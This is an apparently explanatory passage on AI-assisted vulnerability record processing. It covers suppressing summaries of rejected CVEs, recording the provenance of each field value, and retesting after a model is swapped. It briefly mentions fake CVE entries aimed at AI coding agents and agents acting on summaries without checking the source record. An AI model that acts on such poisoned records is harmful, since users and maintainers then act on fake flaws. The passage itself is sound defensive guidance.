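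Open WebUI has an obvious interest in getting these summaries removed, and two examples don't show how common the problem is. But its explanation is convincing, and it means that a grounding check that compares a summary with the stored fields could miss the problem, because the fields support the summary.

The remedy is to check the record's state before the model starts. If the state is "rejected", the software should generate only a notice of the withdrawal and delete any summary that a model wrote earlier. This matters even more when another program reads the result, because an agent may act on a summary without opening the original record. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, describes AI coding agents as the targets of fake entries such as those about SQLite.

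Copies can also look like independent confirmation. The text on Vulners cited other databases in support of the withdrawn flaw, but databases often copy the same record. A reader can discount such agreement only if each database records where its data came from.

### Recording where each value came from

Until March 2025, the NVD's system could not attribute data to its source. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that this delayed work on the backlog. NIST was unwilling to use CISA's enrichment data because the data would have appeared to come from an NVD analyst. Analysts also had to complete every field before they could publish a record, so they couldn't release CISA's ratings and fill in the rest later.

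The inspectors thought that NIST had let a concern about which of two federal agencies to credit delay urgent work. Their criticism of the delay was fair, but the concern was reasonable. If CISA's mistake had appeared under NIST's name, users would have reported it to the wrong agency, and the other records with the same problem would have been hard to find.

CVE records now keep some of this information. CISA's *Unlocking Vulnrichment* explains that the agency's additions go into a separate labelled section of each record, so a program can read CISA's assessment without confusing it with the CNA's. A label for the organisation doesn't reveal whether a person or a model chose the value, however, and a team that uses both needs more detail. For the corrected PaperQueue rating, it could store:

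| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Field and value | Privileges required: low |
| Earlier value | None |
| Source | Larkfield's advisory, second revision |
| Supporting passage | "any logged-in user" |
| Drafted by | Name and version of the model and prompt |
| Reviewed by | Analyst's name, date, and whether they saw the draft first |
| Reason for the change | A login is a privilege |

With this history, the team can find every record that depends on the advisory if Larkfield revises it, and every value from a model that later proves unreliable. The note about whether the analyst saw the draft helps the team choose reference labels for its next test, because judgements made without seeing the draft make better labels.

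### Testing again after a model change

A supplier may replace a model with a newer one that is better on average but makes different mistakes. A team should run both versions on the same labelled records to find out what changed.

Suppose a team compares an old and a new model on 300 records. The new model corrects 30 records that the old one got wrong, but gets 18 wrong that the old one got right. Its accuracy is therefore four percentage points higher, a net gain of 12 records. If the two models were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about 11% of the time, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. The 18 new errors are worth checking regardless. If most of them are missed versions, the team may prefer the old model for that field.

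Changes to the software and data around a model can affect a tool's answers as much as the model itself. Red Hat Product Security's *Releases* lists changes to Aegis, a tool that suggests weakness types for vulnerabilities. Among other changes, Red Hat limited the suggestions to one part of the CWE list, removed an outside source of information and updated the software that connects to the model. Any of these could change Aegis's answers. Red Hat also expanded its automated tests of the suggestions, which lets developers check for new errors when they make such changes.

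A test set of old records isn't enough. When Ghosh and colleagues added information about attack methods to their model's input, it made almost no difference on their held-out evaluations but considerably improved results on new flaws and products after release. An old test could miss a decline in the same way. The team should add recent records to its test set and go back to reviewing a larger random sample for the first few weeks. It also has to reset its confidence thresholds, because a score of 0.90 from the new model may not mean what it did before.
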